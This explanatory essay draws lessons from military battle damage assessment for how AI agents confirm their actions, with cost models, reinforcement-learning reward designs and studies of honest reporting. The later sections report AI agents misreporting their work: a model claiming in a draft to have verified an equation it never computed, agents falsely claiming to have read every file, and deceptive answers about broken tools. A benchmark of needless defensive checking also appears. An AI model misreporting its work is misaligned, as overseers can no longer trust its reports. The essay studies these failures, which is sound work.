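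The assessors at the air operations centre were also not using the program that showed last-minute changes of target. Without it, they could spend their time on a target that the commander had dropped and have no time left for its replacement. Diehl and Sloan's team added fields to the program for the damage, the overall assessment and any recommendation to strike again. The team also built a web database where anyone about to repeat a strike could see in one place whether the last strike had hit the target, what damage it had done, whether analysts recommended another attack and which mission was due next.

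Analysts in the exercise relied almost entirely on pictures, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other kinds of source, such as intercepted signals. Pictures are a poor way to judge whether a target still works. A photograph may show a radar dish still standing, while a day without any detected signals from it suggests that the radar is broken. But the crew could also have switched it off to avoid attack, so neither source is enough on its own.

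The results of the programme are harder to judge. *Joint Battle Damage Assessment (JBDA)* calls it a success and reports that 19 of its improvements became permanent products. But according to GAO, adoption was voluntary in early 2004 and many of the improvements had not spread beyond Korea. Neither the official summary nor Diehl and Sloan's article gives an overall figure for how much faster or more accurate assessments became. The number of products that commands adopted measures activity, so it has the same weakness as a count of destroyed targets.

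Diehl and Sloan argue that damage assessment fails mainly because of how the military carries it out. In their view, it fails when commanders leave it out of their plans, staff it with untrained people and connect it to computers that cannot exchange data. This is a persuasive explanation of the delays, which better planning, training and equipment could remedy. It explains Kosovo less well, because a well-trained analyst with a fast connection could still have mistaken milk cartons for a tank there.

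### Predicting the damage instead of looking

Some commanders avoid the delay by accepting a computer model's estimate of what a precision weapon should have done, a practice Diehl and Sloan describe as a trend. Supporters point to the weapons' accuracy and would rather use scarce sensors to find new targets. Opponents reply that a predicted hit does not show whether the target still functions or whether the strike served its wider purpose.

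A commander needs to know what a particular strike did, and a prediction based on how the weapon usually performs cannot establish that. Suppose a model predicts that each of 1,000 strikes will destroy its target, and it is right 95 percent of the time. About 50 targets will still be working, but the model will list them as destroyed, so the commander cannot use it to find them. An agent that marks every charge as paid because the billing service is usually reliable will miss failed charges in the same way.

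The move to smaller weapons can also make it harder to confirm that a strike had its intended effect. Militaries use these weapons, or attack without explosives, to limit collateral damage, but both leave fewer visible traces.

### Iran's nuclear sites in 2025

On 22 June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. That night, President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Two days later, news organisations reported an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the attack had delayed the nuclear programme by only a few months. The agency called it preliminary and low-confidence. The CIA's director then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several destroyed facilities, and in early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years.

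These statements were partly about different things. A facility may take years to rebuild while the wider programme recovers sooner, if the country has spare equipment and material elsewhere. The enrichment halls at Fordow lie deep inside a mountain, so a satellite could photograph the holes where the bombs went in but not the machines below. The surface damage was clear within a day, but it was much less certain whether the site could still function and how long recovery would take. The word "obliterated" did not convey that uncertainty.

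Later evidence supported the reports of severe damage but did not settle the length of the delay. In November 2025, the UN's nuclear inspectors still had no access to the three bombed sites. They could not verify the location or condition of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Any estimate of how soon Iran could recover depends heavily on that stockpile, and more photographs of collapsed tunnels could not show what had happened to it.

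### A thousand targets in a day, and what AI could do

The 2026 campaign against Iran opened with strikes on about 1,000 targets in the first day. At that pace, assessors fall behind quickly. If forces strike *s* targets a day and analysts can assess only *a* of them, working in order, a target struck after *t* days waits for

*(s/a − 1) × t* days

Suppose that 60 analysts, roughly the number Central Command had in 2003, each assess ten targets a day, for a total of 600. If strikes continued at 1,000 a day, a target hit at the end of the third day would wait another two days to be assessed. The analysts' speed and the steady pace of strikes are hypothetical, but even a small daily shortfall can build into a serious backlog over a long campaign. In practice, commanders would put the most urgent targets first, which would shorten the wait for those and lengthen it for the rest.

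Software that reads images could raise *a* considerably. In disaster relief, for example, researchers train models to compare satellite images taken before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. They use xBD, a collection of such images that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its partners released in 2019. It covers disasters such as floods, fires and earthquakes and labels more than 850,000 buildings. People graded the damage to each building on a four-step scale from "no damage" to "destroyed".

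Such a model covers the physical level of an assessment. Its labels record what a building looks like from above, so it can't learn from them whether a power plant still produces electricity. Data from natural disasters also contains no decoys, so a model trained on it hasn't learned to tell real targets from fake ones and may confidently grade the damage to a fake tank.

Reading pictures faster would still leave several of the older delays in place. A model cannot assess a target that no aircraft has photographed, and its assessment is of little use if it takes four hours to appear on a website. A model could also help by converting the 23 report formats into one, though somebody would have to check that it had not confused one target with another. Navasardyan and colleagues found that vision models judging robots tended to answer "success". Where pictures are ambiguous, that tendency would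 be dangerous in a model used to inform soldiers about what lies ahead.

### What software agents can borrow

The three levels of damage assessment apply to an agent's work with little change.

| Level | After a raid on a bridge | After a charge of 120 dollars that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Has a span fallen? | Is there a record of the charge? |
| Functional | Can vehicles still cross? | Has the invoice closed? |
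| Wider system | Do supplies still reach the front by another route? | Has the shop released the customer's order? |

Software usually makes the first row of the table easy to check, so an agent may be tempted to stop there. But the order can still sit in a warehouse after the invoice has closed, because the update never reached another program. How far down the table the agent should check depends on what the user asked for. A user who wrote "get this order out today" wants more than one who wrote "charge the customer", and the agent should work out which result the user wants before it acts.

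Agents could also copy the practice of grading confidence, because the label "unknown" can cover very different cases. A charge with no record after one minute may well still be on its way. If there is still no record after a day and the provider's log is also empty, the charge has probably failed, though that does not justify another charge without a key. If the agent reports the grade and its evidence separately for the charge and the invoice, the next person can continue from there.

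The claims about weapons in 1991 are a good reason not to let whoever carried out an action be the only judge of it. But the assessors in Korea were so separate from the people running the attacks that they missed changes of target, and Diehl and Sloan want the two groups to work together much more closely. A software team can apply both lessons by having the checker make its own judgment while giving it access to the same record of requests, cancellations and pending retries as the agent. Without the record of a cancellation, a checker may report the missing order as a failure and prompt somebody to place it again.

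Deception, another part of the military problem, mostly doesn't carry over, because most services an agent uses aren't designed to mislead it. A billing service may return old data, but it isn't built to list fake charges. An agent needs to be as suspicious as an analyst in Kosovo mainly when it deals with people who gain from misleading it, such as a buyer who sends a forged receipt. It should then check the bank account for the payment and give the receipt little weight.

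The aim of a strike also differs from that of a payment, which must happen only once. A second bomb on a fallen bridge wastes a weapon and endangers people, but the bridge stays down, so destruction is nearly idempotent in its effect on the target. A commander who is unsure whether a strike worked may therefore have good reason to strike again if a surviving target would threaten soldiers and the risk to civilians is acceptable. An agent that copied the habit of 1991 and repeated a charge to make sure it went through would turn a correct payment into a wrong one. An idempotency key, which has no equivalent in an air force, would prevent this.

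An air force has few sensors and must often choose between using them to check the last target and using them to find the next. An agent can usually check its last action with one more query, which rarely takes anything away from its other work. But agents face a similar limit when only a person can find out what happened. For example, a payment provider's support staff can look into only a handful of missing charges in an afternoon.

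## When is a check worth its cost?

Fetching a list of charges takes an agent about a second, while asking a payment provider about a missing charge can take an afternoon. Either check is worth making only if it costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Whether to check after an unclear reply depends on six quantities. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
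|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action did not happen | 0.3 |
| *D* | Cost of a duplicate | 100 dollars |
| *M* | Cost of leaving the action undone | 80 dollars |
| *c* | Cost of the check | 2 dollars |
| *a* | Chance that the check misses an effect that is there | 0.1 |
| *b* | Chance that the check reports an effect that is absent | 0.02 |

A blind retry causes a duplicate whenever the first attempt worked, and giving up leaves the job undone whenever it failed. An agent that checks first, and retries only if it finds nothing, pays for the check and for the check's two kinds of error. The expected costs in dollars are

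*blind retry = (1 − p)D = 70*

*giving up = pM = 24*

*checking first = c + (1 − p)aD + pbM = 2 + 7 + 0.48 = 9.48*

Checking is clearly best here, and most of its remaining cost comes from the 10 percent of real effects that it misses. If that share rises, giving up eventually becomes cheaper. The two cost the same when

*a = (p(1 − b)M − c) / ((1 − p)D) ≈ 0.31*

An agent whose searches miss more than about a third of recent charges should therefore leave this charge alone and report it as unresolved. The rule assumes that a retry works and that a mistaken report of failure does no harm. If a clerk might read the report and charge the customer by hand, giving up costs more than 24 dollars.

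The rule also shows why an idempotency key is better than a check. With a reliable key, a repeat can't cause a duplicate, so *D* is zero and the agent can safely retry without checking.

### A check has to be able to change the decision

Suppose the agent will retry no matter what the check finds. Before the check, retrying has an expected cost of 70 dollars. The check has a 0.364 probability of finding no charge, which lowers the expected cost to about 19 dollars, and a 0.636 probability of finding a charge, which raises it to about 99 dollars. The average is still 70 dollars, so the two dollars spent on the check are wasted.

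*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that rely on stored beliefs, a check is worthwhile exactly when it can change the agent's next action. A system built on this principle stops checking once another check would not be worthwhile. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, it spent 33.9 percent less on checks than a fixed policy and was no worse at recognising when it was safe to go ahead.

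An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a person. After an empty search in the example, there is still a 19 percent chance that the customer has paid, so a retry has an expected cost of 19 dollars. Asking a person who can find out for certain is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If asking costs 10 dollars, searching first and asking only after an empty result costs 6.12 dollars on average, compared with 10 dollars for asking every time and 9.48 dollars for never asking.

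### Shoot, look, shoot

Militaries face a similar choice about whether to assess the damage before a second strike. Operations researchers call this tactic *shoot-look-shoot*, and Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) review the work on it in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*. In their basic example, a weapon destroys its target 90 percent of the time. Firing two shots at once succeeds 99 percent of the time. Firing one, looking, and firing again only if the first shot failed succeeds just as often but uses 1.1 shots on average.

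The saving is larger for a defender with more shots. Suppose that a battery has four interceptors to stop one incoming missile, and each has a 0.7 chance of success. At least one of the four hits with probability 1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 99.2 percent. If the crew looks after each shot, the average number fired is

*1 + 0.3 + 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.4*

Now suppose that the crew mistakes a miss for a hit 20 percent of the time. It fires again only after a miss that it has recognised, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Its chance of stopping the missile falls to

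*0.7 × (1 + 0.24 + 0.24<sup>2</sup> + 0.24<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 92 percent*

The missile now gets through about ten times as often. The table compares this plan with two others, assuming the crew always recognises a hit.

| Plan | Success with perfect looks (%) | Interceptors used | Success if 20% of misses look like hits (%) | Interceptors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire all four at once | 99.2 | 4 | 99.2 | 4 |
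| Fire two, look, fire two more if needed | 99.2 | 2.2 | 97.6 | 2.1 |
| Fire one at a time and look after each | 99.2 | 1.4 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

Firing two interceptors before looking recovers most of the lost protection and uses, on average, less than one extra interceptor. Air planners sometimes attack critical targets with extraordinary numbers of weapons because they doubt that they will get good information quickly, a practice Yost and Washburn describe in *Optimizing Assignment of Air-to-Ground Assets and BDA Sensors* as an informal "pummel factor".

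The crew's dangerous error is seeing a hit that did not happen (*b* in the cost rule), and extra shots protect against it. For an agent that charges customers, the more expensive error is usually missing a charge that did happen (*a*), and extra requests make that worse.

Looking has a price in some of these models too. In one example from Glazebrook and Washburn, a surviving target costs the marksman 64 and each look costs 8. A strong weapon costs 8 per shot and misses half the time, while a weak one costs 3 and misses 80 percent of the time. The best plan is to fire both, look, and repeat until the target is destroyed, which costs an average of

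*(8 + 3 + 8) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 31.67*

Firing the strong weapon twice and leaving without looking costs 32, including the risk that the target survives. Looking therefore saves almost nothing here when it costs as much as a shot.

The best first move depends on how likely it is that the target is still standing. With these numbers, the marksman should stop if the chance is below 23 percent, fire the weak weapon once if it is between 23 and 26 percent, look if it is between 26 and 47 percent, and fire before looking if it is above 47 percent. The agent's rule is similar. With the illustrative costs, giving up is best if *p* is below 0.14, a blind retry is best if it is above 0.96, and checking is best in between.

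### Incomplete damage information

In other models, the marksman sees only some results. Kress and Manor (1997) considered a marksman who may destroy a target without realising it and keep firing. As Glazebrook and Washburn describe the model, a surviving target gives no signal, and a destroyed one gives confirmation only sometimes. Without a confirmation, the marksman therefore can't tell whether the target survived, just as an agent can't tell after a timeout whether its action took effect.

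The shooter has a fixed number of shots and wants to destroy as many targets as possible. Kress and Manor proved that the best policy is always to fire at the target with the largest immediate expected gain. If the targets are identical, this means firing at whichever target not confirmed destroyed has received the fewest shots. This policy requires constant switching between targets, which takes time. Aviv and Kress, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of shoot–look–shoot tactics* (1998), explored policies that switch less and do almost as well.

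An agent with several unconfirmed charges can't use this policy as it stands, because the model treats a shot at a destroyed target as wasted but otherwise harmless. These models also require a target to be either destroyed or intact, so they can't represent a batch that stopped halfway.

### Spending a limited number of checks

An agent may have more unresolved actions than it can check, especially if each check takes up a person's time. *Verify What Matters* (Tang and Zhan, 2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which actions to check before the agent carries them out. According to Li, the method divides a limited checking budget among an agent's actions based on the damage that would follow from a mistake. *TwinCheck* (2026), which also checks agents' actions in advance, describes the method similarly. Li suggests that a similar approach could reduce the delay a guard adds by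 checking before retries.

After an unclear reply, the size of the possible harm can be a poor guide to the value of a check, though it is a sensible starting point. Suppose an agent can ask about only one of three actions, and the answers are as reliable as in the first example. The figures are again invented, and the costs are in dollars.

| Action with an unclear result | *p* | *D* | *M* | Lowest expected cost without a check | Lowest expected cost with a check | Saving |
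|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge to one customer | 0.3 | 100 | 80 | 24 | 7.48 | 16.52 |
| Email to 5,000 customers | 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 150 | 23 | 127 |
| Transfer to a supplier | 0.02 | 5,000 | 200 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A duplicate transfer would do by far the most harm, but checking whether the first one went through gains nothing, because the agent should not repeat the transfer whatever the search finds. It almost certainly went through, and even if the search finds no record of it, there is still an 83 percent chance that it did. The agent should check the email instead, because that is the action it is most uncertain about, and sending it twice or not at all would be harmful.

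The shortage also determines what a check costs. If the agent uses its only question on the charge, the cost is the 127 dollars it could have saved by asking about the email. Glazebrook and Washburn describe a method for large air campaigns that applies the same principle. Planners don't have to decide in advance what a look is worth, because the method calculates its value from the number of looks available and the targets that need them.

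In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated steps that change something from steps that only read, and looked for the first wrong step that turned a success into a failure. Each additional wrong change cut the odds of success by up to 92 percent in airline customer-service tasks and up to 96 percent in retail ones. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80 percent of the time, a 92 percent cut in the odds would lower the success rate to about 24 percent. This supports prioritizing checks on changes over checks on reads, although hard tasks may produce both more wrong changes and more failures.

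Agents can choose badly when they decide for themselves how to use a limited number of checks. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes from earlier work, with links to the records behind them, and could open only two records before deciding. They tended to leave a critical constraint unchecked, which was dangerous when the constraint was out of date. The researchers tried to fix this by reserving one of the two checks for the record the decision depended on.

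An agent whose budget for checks is too small may also act without the evidence it needs. *Safe Under Budget?* studied web agents using a 7-billion-parameter model and found that insufficient checking budgets led to unsafe side effects, even in runs where the agent reached the task's end state. Stronger models may handle such limits better. A company that caps an agent's tool calls should reserve some for checks, or the agent may use them all on actions.

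An agent may check more than it needs to if the request sets no limit. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, includes a task in which GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether a project's tests passed. When the request included a sentence naming one test command as sufficient, the agent ran only that command. Without that sentence, it also checked unrelated optional components. Naming a sufficient check is an easy way to keep *c* small.

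### Reversibility and speed

The cost rule treats *D* and *M* as fixed, but they often depend on whether the agent can correct its mistake later. An agent that hasn't sent an email can still send it later, but it can't recall a second copy. Until the email is due, leaving it unsent only delays it, so the agent has time for a slower and better check. But if a rent payment is due at midnight, failing to make it by then may also be irreversible. The agents in LIMBO showed no sign of distinguishing between omissions they could fix later and those they couldn't.

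Some mistakes are easier to catch before the agent acts. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a fixed program that inspects each action and admits or refuses it. If the program refuses a valid action, the agent learns this and can try again, but if it admits a harmful one, the damage may go unnoticed. The design therefore allows some unnecessary refusals to avoid silent failures. A check of this kind could have stopped the command that deleted Grigorev's database, but it can't resolve a timeout, where the question is what happened after the agent acted.

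Requiring evidence can leave actions unresolved when the checking system breaks. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested a configuration that would not mark an action as finished without saved evidence. When evidence saving was deliberately made to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. That may be the right outcome for large transfers, but for routine notifications the backlog could do more harm than the occasional duplicate.

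A missile defender may have little time to check whether its shots hit, and the speed of the attack limits how many rounds it can fire. In the model that Glazebrook and Washburn describe, the defender holds some interceptors back in the early rounds, to avoid wasting them on missiles already destroyed, and fires all that remain in the last round. Few software tasks are this urgent, and some that are, such as shutting down a compromised account, are idempotent, so an agent can safely repeat them without checking first.

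### When two checks make the same mistake

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. In the opening example, suppose the agent makes another two-dollar check whenever the first finds nothing, and retries only if the second also finds nothing. If each check independently misses 10 percent of real charges, both miss only 1 percent, and the expected cost falls from 9.48 to 4.38 dollars. If both read the same out-of-date copy of the database, the second repeats the first one's mistake, and the expected cost rises to 10.21 dollars.

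A second model may not check an agent's work any more independently than a second query would. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) compares two methods of checking an agent's proposed actions. The older method, ACCORD, approves an action unless it confirms a violation. The new one, BlackSwan, writes down ways the action could be wrong and then tests them. In failed tasks, each ACCORD check made an average of 0.26 reads that the agent had not already made, compared with 0.91 for BlackSwan. In 53.1 percent of its failures, ACCORD did not read from the application where the fault lay, compared with 11.3 percent for BlackSwan.

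The drawback of this thoroughness was that BlackSwan rejected 54.4 percent of actions, compared with 8.4 percent for ACCORD. Neither method can detect a required change that the agent never made, because both examine only proposed changes. Such omissions were the most common error in every agent tested. A final check against the postcondition could catch them.

Shoot-look-shoot calculations, including the 99.2 percent figure in the interceptor example, also depend on each shot hitting or missing independently of the others. If a radar fault makes all four shots miss in 5 percent of attacks, the success rate can't exceed 95 percent, however carefully the crew looks between shots.

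### Estimating the quantities

A company rarely knows *p*, *a* or *D*, but it may not need exact values. Suppose 60 of its last 200 timed-out charges never ran. Then *p* is probably between 0.24 and 0.36, well inside the range where checking is best. But an outage could change *p* within minutes, so last month's average may be wrong during an outage, when the agent needs it most.

The miss rate *a* is harder to estimate, because a missed effect may go unnoticed until a customer complains about a duplicate. A company could run its usual read-back immediately after charges it knows succeeded and count how often the read-back finds nothing. This count would include misses caused by read lag, but not those caused by requests delayed in transit.

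*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies spend little on checking when they pay little of the cost of failure. Suppose the company in the example counts only a three-dollar refund fee as the cost of a duplicate, *D*, and ignores the customer's trouble. A blind retry then costs it 2.10 dollars, and checking first costs 2.69. The company would save money by not checking, but 70 percent of the retries would charge a customer twice. Liability for the customer's losses would raise the company's *D* and could make checking worthwhile again.

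Late commits cause a further difficulty, because *a* then depends on when the agent looks. If the delay varies, *a* falls gradually as the agent waits. Suppose that half the timed-out requests that eventually work have already taken effect, and the other half have the variable delays in Li's experiment, from 40 seconds to two hours. If reads are always current, a check *t* seconds after the request, for *t* between 40 and 7,200, misses a share

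*a(t) = ½ × (1 − ln(t/40) / ln(180))*

An immediate check misses half the effects, so checking and then retrying costs $37.48, compared with $24 for giving up. After a five-minute wait, the two cost about the same. After an hour, checking costs only $7.15, not counting the delay. If each minute of delay costs ten cents, the best time to check is a little over an hour after the request, at a total cost of about $13. If each minute costs a dollar, checking is never cheaper than giving up, however long the agent waits.

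## Can agents be trained to check their effects?

Companies train most agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many practice tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely. Whether the model learns to check its actions depends on what the program scores and how often the practice tools fail.

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 points for a check and 1 point for a duplicate action. When the acknowledgement of an action gets lost, the agent repeats it unless a check has shown that the action worked. The table gives the average penalty per action. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real training run.

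| Lost acknowledgements | Never check | Check after every action | Check only after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If 1 in 200 acknowledgements is lost, the burden of checking every action is twice the harm of the duplicates it prevents. If 1 in 5 is lost, the burden is a twentieth of the harm. Checking only after a timeout is best in both cases, but a model has to encounter timeouts in practice to learn this. At the lower rate, 1,000 practice actions would produce about five timeouts. If the practice tools never fail, there are none, and every check only lowers the model's score.

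The scoring can also miss a duplicate if the agent later deletes it. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a reward with three parts: how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, whether the final database state is correct, and a deduction for long sequences. If an agent adds a row twice and then deletes the second copy, the final state is correct, so the agent loses points only for the extra calls. Reading back a result also adds a call, so the agent can lose points for checking its work too.

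Other rewards penalise extra calls directly. *IACM-RL* (2026) deducts half a point for each redundant call, and *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) deducts points for calls beyond a budget that grows with the task's complexity. Without such penalties, a model can improve its score by calling every tool that might be relevant. Removing the budget in *Synthesize and Reward* lowered the combined benchmark results by about nine points. But unless the designer allows for read-backs, the reward can penalise a second look at the charges as much as a second charge. These penalties also don't address redelivery, where the agent makes only one call.

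### Learning from examples of recovery

Developers can train a model on examples of recovering from errors. In *PALADIN* (2025), Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues took recorded tool-use tasks, cut them off at the first error and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers. They trained four open models to imitate more than 50,000 records, about 80 percent of which contained a failure, and gave extra weight to the recovery steps. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the remedy for it.

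With Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the agent recovered from 90 percent of failures, up from 24 percent before training. Without the stored remedies, the trained model recovered from 61 percent, so the remedies account for more than two fifths of the gain.

Some of these remedies are dangerous for payments. The agent is supposed to wait and retry after a timeout, and to make three or four attempts after an internal server error before giving up. If the first charge went through, these retries will charge the customer again, perhaps several times. The agent is also supposed to distinguish a failed connection from a missing answer. This distinction is useful because a request that never connected cannot have run, but the remedy in both cases is to retry.

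The tests could not have exposed this problem. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the runs, and Li points out that neither PALADIN nor similar work tracks whether a failed action took effect. Vuddanti and colleagues also report good results on errors absent from the training data. But eleven of the twelve figures for these errors match the main test's figures after rounding, so both sets may describe the same runs.

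The method could teach agents to check their effects if its training examples showed agents checking. For each payment that times out, the training data would need one record in which the agent searches for the charge, finds it and moves on, and another in which it finds no charge and has good evidence that the request can no longer take effect.

### Practising with faulty tools

In reinforcement learning, the model can discover its own ways to recover if the practice tools sometimes fail. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on simulated retail customer service. Each tool call had a 40 percent chance of failing, with at most five failures per task. In some tasks a tool stayed blocked, so the agent had to use another. In others every route was blocked, and the agent was supposed to hand the matter to a person. A completed task earned up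 to one point, with a deduction for long runs. Repeating the same call could also reduce the reward, and an agent that made it four or more times earned nothing.

Training raised the success rate with faulty tools from 20.1 to 26.4 percent on 402 held-out tasks. The untrained model did better, at 36.9 percent, when given written notes on which tools could replace each other and which errors usually went away. With both training and notes, the success rate was 40.8 percent. Training alone helped much less outside retail, with gains of 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general set of tool calls. Each model was trained only once, so gains this small could be due to chance.

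The more serious limitation is that every visible error in this simulator meant the call had not run. A model trained there learns that it is safe to repeat a call after a timeout, which is the opposite of what it needs to know about payments. The repetition rule does not correct this, because it counts identical calls regardless of what they did. An agent that safely checks the status of one payment four times would lose all its points.

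Developers also have to decide how often the tools should fail. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model tolerated occasional "tool not available" errors, but training became slower and less stable when the errors affected 10 percent of calls. Several teams therefore begin with mild faults and add harder ones as the model improves. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model trained this way, with failed calls, inconsistent replies and partial results. The model did much better with faulty tools and no worse on ordinary benchmarks.

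In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), similar training reduced the average number of tool calls per task under faulty conditions from 13.9 to 11.4. The average does not show whether the agents repeated fewer actions blindly or checked their effects less often.

### Scoring the effects themselves

A hidden ledger like LIMBO's could supply the reward as well as the grade. If effect *j* should happen *r<sub>j</sub>* times, happened *x<sub>j</sub>* times and still stands *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* times at the end, and the agent made *n* checks, one possible reward is

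*R = 1 − d Σ<sub>j</sub> max(0, x<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>) − m Σ<sub>j</sub> max(0, r<sub>j</sub> − ℓ<sub>j</sub>) − cn*

If *d* and *m* are 1 and *c* is 0.01, an agent that charges the customer twice and refunds one charge scores 0, while an agent that checks once and leaves a single charge scores 0.99.

Such a reward also deducts points for duplicates that the agent could not have prevented, such as a redelivered request to a tool without keys. This matters less when training compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, as many current methods do. If every attempt in the group meets the same fault, an unavoidable duplicate lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect what the model learns. If the tool accepts a key, the attempts that used one score higher than the rest, so the model learns to attach it.

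A bigger problem is that training can reward luck, since a blind retry earns full points whenever the first request never ran. To avoid this, a trainer could replay each decision in matched worlds, as Liu and colleagues do, and average the reward.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to train a model directly against duplicate effects and then test it on unfamiliar tools. *StateAlign* (2026) comes close in one respect. It gives an agent no reward for carrying out the main action before it has the information it needs, and in some tasks it also checks whether the agent correctly continues or stops after the action succeeds. But success depends on calling the right functions with the right details, and the training doesn't include actions that succeed but return a reply reporting failure.

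OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says the company trained its GPT-5.6 models to avoid a different unwanted effect, overwriting other people's changes. Earlier models had relied on extra cautionary instructions. Sol, the largest of the new models, matched its predecessor at finishing tasks without overwriting anything, but did slightly worse when measured only on avoiding overwrites.

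Indirect evidence also suggests that training can teach checking. In LIMBO, GPT-6 Astra avoided the duplicates that GPT-4.1 usually caused with the same tools and instructions, so the difference must come from the models. It is unclear which part of their training produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better behaviour in general to changes ranging from its initial training data to the grading of reinforcement learning, and does not single out checking.

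When an agent works on a computer screen, there may be no reliable record of what it did to score it from, so a second model may have to judge whether it succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to turn on "Do Not Disturb". The agent's screenshots don't show whether it did, so the judging model opens the system menu and finds the setting still off. A judge that only read the screenshots might have rewarded the failure. But a judge that clicks can also change what it is meant to inspect. In this example, the judge opened the wrong window and had to close it.

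### Predicting what an action will change

Other research trains models to predict the results of their actions. *VAGEN* (2025) trains agents that work from images to describe the current situation and predict the next one as part of their reasoning. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains the agent without rewards to predict what it will observe after an action. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduces that method with the model's own attempts. The model tries each task four times, and the training data are three actions from the best attempt and what the model saw after each.

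An agent that predicts the outcome of an action can compare its prediction with what it sees next, but that is usually the reply, which may not match what the action did. A model could learn to predict exactly how often a billing service times out without learning to tell whether the customer has paid. Training only on examples from the best attempt probably also leaves out many of the failures the model could learn most from.

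To verify an action's effect, the model should first predict what a later query will show. Before making a $120 charge, for example, it would write that the list of charges should gain one entry if the request works and stay the same if it doesn't. Training could then reward it for running the query, comparing the result with both predictions and choosing the right next step.

The phone agent from *Don't Act Blindly* works somewhat like this, but its training doesn't teach it what to do when it lands on the wrong page. It usually has to go back before it can continue, and it needs to check what going back did, too. Pressing "Back" after a payment does not cancel the charge, and on some websites it can lead the agent to submit the form again.

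Agents also need to recognise when they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated environments and recorded separately whether they reached the goal and whether they reported it. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal but failed to report success in only four runs. Moving around after finishing does little harm, but an agent that keeps working on an invoice after the customer has paid might charge the customer again.

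### Training for honest reports

Honest reporting needs separate training and tests, because an agent can check its work carefully and still misreport it, or skip the check and admit that it did. An honest report can still be wrong, since the agent may not know, for example, that a charge request was delivered twice.

OpenAI describes training of this kind in its system card for GPT-5. The company gave the model tasks it could not fully complete, such as coding without the network access it needed or answering questions with a broken web browser, and rewarded it for saying so. The table compares the trained model with OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3.

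| Situation | Deceptive answers from o3 (%) | Deceptive answers from GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87 | 9 |
| Sample of real conversations | 4.8 | 2.1 |

The models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. An automatic monitor produced the figures for real conversations, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were not deceptive.

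Later models still have this problem. OpenAI predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. Yet during internal use, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When questioned, Sol found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

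False reports are also common when nothing is broken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted within their memory. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews, they falsely claimed to have read everything or did not mention the files they had missed. Agents that made the false claim missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

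Smyth and colleagues compare each report with the record of what the agent did, so they don't have to guess its intentions. A trainer could use the same comparison as a reward. If an agent writes "I confirmed the charge", the record must contain a query made after the charge.

That rule would not catch an agent that makes a real but limited check and overstates what it showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies 56 claims of this kind. In a related case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for some tables. A report is safer if it states only what the check showed, such as "the list contains one new charge".

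The kind of failure used in training also matters. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Paturi (2026) gave models tool replies that contained no usable answer. None of the models' answers were dishonest when the reply was marked as an error, but 45.3 percent were dishonest when it was marked "ok" and the value was missing, damaged or out of date. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), partial data caused the most invented answers, while outright refusals tended to produce honest reports of failure.

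OpenAI's broken-tool training for GPT-5 switched tools off or made them return error codes. Models now report these kinds of failures most honestly. Training agents to check their effects would also need failures with no visible error, such as a batch that stops halfway but returns a success reply.

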